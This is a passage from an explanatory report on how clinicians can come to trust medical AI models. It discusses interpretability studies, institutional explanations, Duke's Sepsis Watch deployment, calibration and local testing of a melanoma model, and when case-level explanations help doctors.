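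Developers may not know what doctors want. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, showed 14 doctors different combinations of information about a heart-failure model and asked how confident each combination made them. Thirty machine-learning specialists guessed the doctors' answers. The combination the specialists expected to inspire the most confidence inspired less than four others did, and the longest inspired less than some shorter ones. The samples were too small to establish which combination was best, and greater confidence would not show that the doctors made better decisions.

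### Relying on what other people know

A doctor who orders a blood test rarely knows how the laboratory's analyser works. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) defends this kind of reliance. Almassi (2007) explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that Hardwig says he believes many things for which he has no evidence himself, because nobody has the time or ability to gather it all. Hardwig argues that such a belief can still be rational if he has good reason to think someone else has the evidence. Röber and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians, and three took a similar view of models, saying that trust comes automatically once a device has passed testing and gained approval, as it does with laboratory equipment.

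The doctor then needs a reason to trust the people who built and tested the model. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call an account of such reasons an institutional explanation. It covers what the designers wanted the model to do, how they worked with doctors, what they did to prevent bias and when someone will check the model again. In their example, doctors pressed a cancer patient to have another round of chemotherapy because a model predicted that it would make the cancer less likely to return. The doctors did not know how the developers had trained the model, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. They also could not name the factors behind the prediction, but knowing them would not have answered the other questions.

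An institutional explanation can mislead people just as a heat map can, because a company can write a reassuring account of its own work. The account is much better evidence if outsiders have checked it. Regulators do some of that checking, but in the United States they often approve models without a clinical trial.

### When nobody understands the model

The comparison with a blood test is limited because somebody understands the blood test. If red blood cells burst in a sample, they leak potassium and the potassium reading is too high. Laboratory staff know this, so they can check for burst cells and ask the doctor for another sample. If nobody understands a diagnostic model in this way, nobody can work out in advance everything that might make its output wrong.

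People can still measure how often such a model is right, but they have to guess which conditions to test, and they may discover other failures only after the model has harmed patients.

Understanding a device doesn't prevent every failure either. Theunissen and Browning discuss the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Researchers had tested it mainly on white people, and it often overestimates oxygen in people with darker skin. But anyone who knows that the device measures light and that skin pigment absorbs light has a reason to test it on different skin colours. Nobody had a comparable reason to expect that a pinker photograph would make one classifier label more skin lesions as melanoma and another label fewer.

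People usually know something about a model even if they cannot follow its calculations. Theunissen and Browning note that a melanoma model relies on appearance, as dermatologists mostly do, and that one trained mainly on light skin is probably less reliable on dark skin. Expert audits can add to this knowledge. The less people know about a model, the more widely and often a hospital needs to test it, and the less the hospital should let it do without a doctor involved.

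How much testing is enough also depends on the alternatives. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a model to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think the risk of using it was arguably no greater than that of the alternatives, because doctors had little other evidence. Eight months later, doctors knew much more, and both the virus and the patients had changed. By then, they argue, hospitals should no longer have relied on the model without an independent test.

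### Sepsis Watch

Duke University's hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a model that looks for early signs of sepsis but gives no reasons for its individual outputs. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built the model. An earlier alert system had failed. It produced more than 100 pop-up warnings a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the warnings.

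The team did not give priority to explaining the new model's outputs. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, and nobody fully understands why it develops. Treatment guidelines are also much the same whatever the cause. The team concentrated on what would happen after the model identified a patient:

1. Every hour, the model uses the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results to calculate a risk score.
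2. A nurse monitors the scores on a tablet, which shows patients who score above 60% in red.
3. The nurse phones the emergency doctor responsible for each of these patients.
4. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If so, the nurse tracks the recommended steps until staff have completed them.

At the 60% threshold, only 20% of the model's warnings were correct, so a doctor who took a score of 60% to mean a 60% chance of sepsis would have greatly overestimated the danger. Knowing the 20% figure, the doctor could treat the phone call as a reason to examine the patient.

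The team built trust in other ways. It trained the model on the hospital's own records, then ran a three-month trial before launch with four clinicians who had helped design the system. Staff received a one-page sheet, designed like a drug label, with the model's accuracy, its appropriate uses, and a warning not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation. The sheet also stated that the model would give no reasons for high scores. The team presented the model's successes and failures at staff meetings. Hospital leaders met monthly to discuss problems, and an outside board oversaw safety. The team also set targets and discussed switching the system off if it missed them.

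Doctors still needed reasons for their decisions, and the nurses helped supply them. Nurses began reading the patient's record before phoning a doctor so that they could answer questions, although nobody had planned this step. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs do not need to be explainable but that clinical decisions do, and that turning an output into an explainable decision takes considerable work.

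An independently funded anthropologist on the project interviewed staff and watched them work. The team concluded that staff may have trusted the model too much at first but adjusted with experience. This is encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from the people who built the system. They did not compare the system with a version that gave explanations, and a trial of its effects was still under way. The project also took two and a half years and required a new full-time position, which many clinics could not afford.

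### What the dermatologist needs

A dermatologist could use a melanoma model on similar terms. The table lists what the dermatologist would need, who could provide it and what evidence they would use.

| What the doctor needs | Who provides it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended patients | The developer | Test results by age, skin colour, part of the body and camera |
| Local error rates | The hospital | Biopsies and follow-up of patients at that clinic |
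| Calibrated probabilities | The developer, with local correction by the hospital | The share of lesions at each score that were melanomas |
| Known failure conditions | The developer and outside auditors | Experiments that change one thing, such as ink or lighting |
| A way to disagree | The hospital | Records of disagreements and of who turned out to be right |
| Feedback on outcomes | The hospital and its pathology laboratory | Later diagnoses, matched to the model's outputs |

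The developer knows which patients were in the training and test data, but only the dermatologist can see whether the current patient resembles them. If the patient's mole is under a fingernail and the test images included no such moles, the published accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model will do on this case.

A hospital can measure local error rates by running the model without showing dermatologists the results, but this takes many patients. Suppose a specialist clinic sees 50 melanomas in three months and the model detects 45. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. A screening clinic that saw 250 patients, 2% of whom had melanoma, would have only five melanomas, so it would need to pool its results with those of similar clinics.

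A probability is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the lesions that score 30% are melanomas. A model can be calibrated at one clinic and not at another. If melanomas and harmless moles look the same at both clinics, and only the share of patients with melanoma differs, the hospital can correct the score:

local odds = stated odds × (odds of melanoma at this clinic / odds at the original clinic).

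Suppose the developer calibrated the model at a clinic where 20% of patients had melanoma (odds of 1:4). At a screening clinic where 2% have it (odds of 1:49), a score of 50% (odds of 1:1) should become about 8% (odds of 4:49).

Six of the 14 Australian participants wanted to know how certain or biased a prediction might be. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* that showing the model's uncertainty helped psychologists at a Danish online clinic trust it, but only for low-risk uses such as screening before an interview. Doctors may not use this information well, though. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians trusted the model's uncertain outputs as much as its confident ones.

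Specialists can do most of the work of finding the conditions under which a model fails. A dermatologist needs to know to photograph a mole before marking it, but doesn't need to study the heat maps from the experiment with surgical ink.

Doctors also need a practical way to disagree with the model. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors in a simulated intensive care unit changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing a model's advice, and they sometimes accepted unsafe advice. One junior doctor in the Australian study worried that clinicians would use such tools as "bargaining chips" in arguments, because people trust written data more than intuition. A hospital could let the dermatologist overrule the model without special permission and send disagreements to a second dermatologist. If it also recorded the biopsy results,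 it could learn in which cases the dermatologist or the model was more likely to be right.

When the dermatologist removes a mole, the laboratory reports whether it was a melanoma, but if they leave it because the model called it benign, they may never learn that the model was wrong. Their experience will therefore make the model seem better at clearing moles than it is. The hospital could re-examine a random sample of cleared patients, but at the screening clinic described earlier, only two of 884 cleared patients had melanoma, so a sample of 100 would have about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of them. Matching the model's outputs to a cancer registry would cover many more patients.

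The case for this list rests on what doctors say they need, the experience at Duke and known ways that models fail. None of the interview studies tested whether doctors who had all six items made better diagnoses.

### When a case-level explanation adds something

A case-level explanation cannot replace the list, because it doesn't show how often the model is right about similar patients. But it can help when the dermatologist and the model disagree. Suppose the dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless, but the model reports melanoma and highlights black dots at the mole's edge. The dermatologist can look again, and if the dots are there, they are a reason for a biopsy whether or not they influenced the model.

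An explanation can also reveal a failure that isn't on the list. If a heat map highlights a reflection from a new camera, the dermatologist can take another photograph and report the problem to the developer. The developer can then test whether reflections change the output and, if they do, warn every clinic. This works only if the method that produced the map is reasonably faithful to the model, which specialists have to establish beforehand.

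Explanations matter more when different reasons would call for different treatment. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma will usually remove the mole whichever sign raised the suspicion. But at the HIV clinic, a patient who keeps missing doses needs different help from one whose virus has become resistant to the drugs. The model's reasons could suggest which problem to investigate, and the doctor could then talk to the patient or order a test.

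Doctors do not need to read an explanation every time. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals and found that no single type of explanation met all their needs. They suggested a quick overview with optional detail. A dermatologist might open the detail only after disagreeing with the model. That would save time, but it would not help when the dermatologist and the model both mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole. The hospital would have to find those cases by following up the patients it had sent home.
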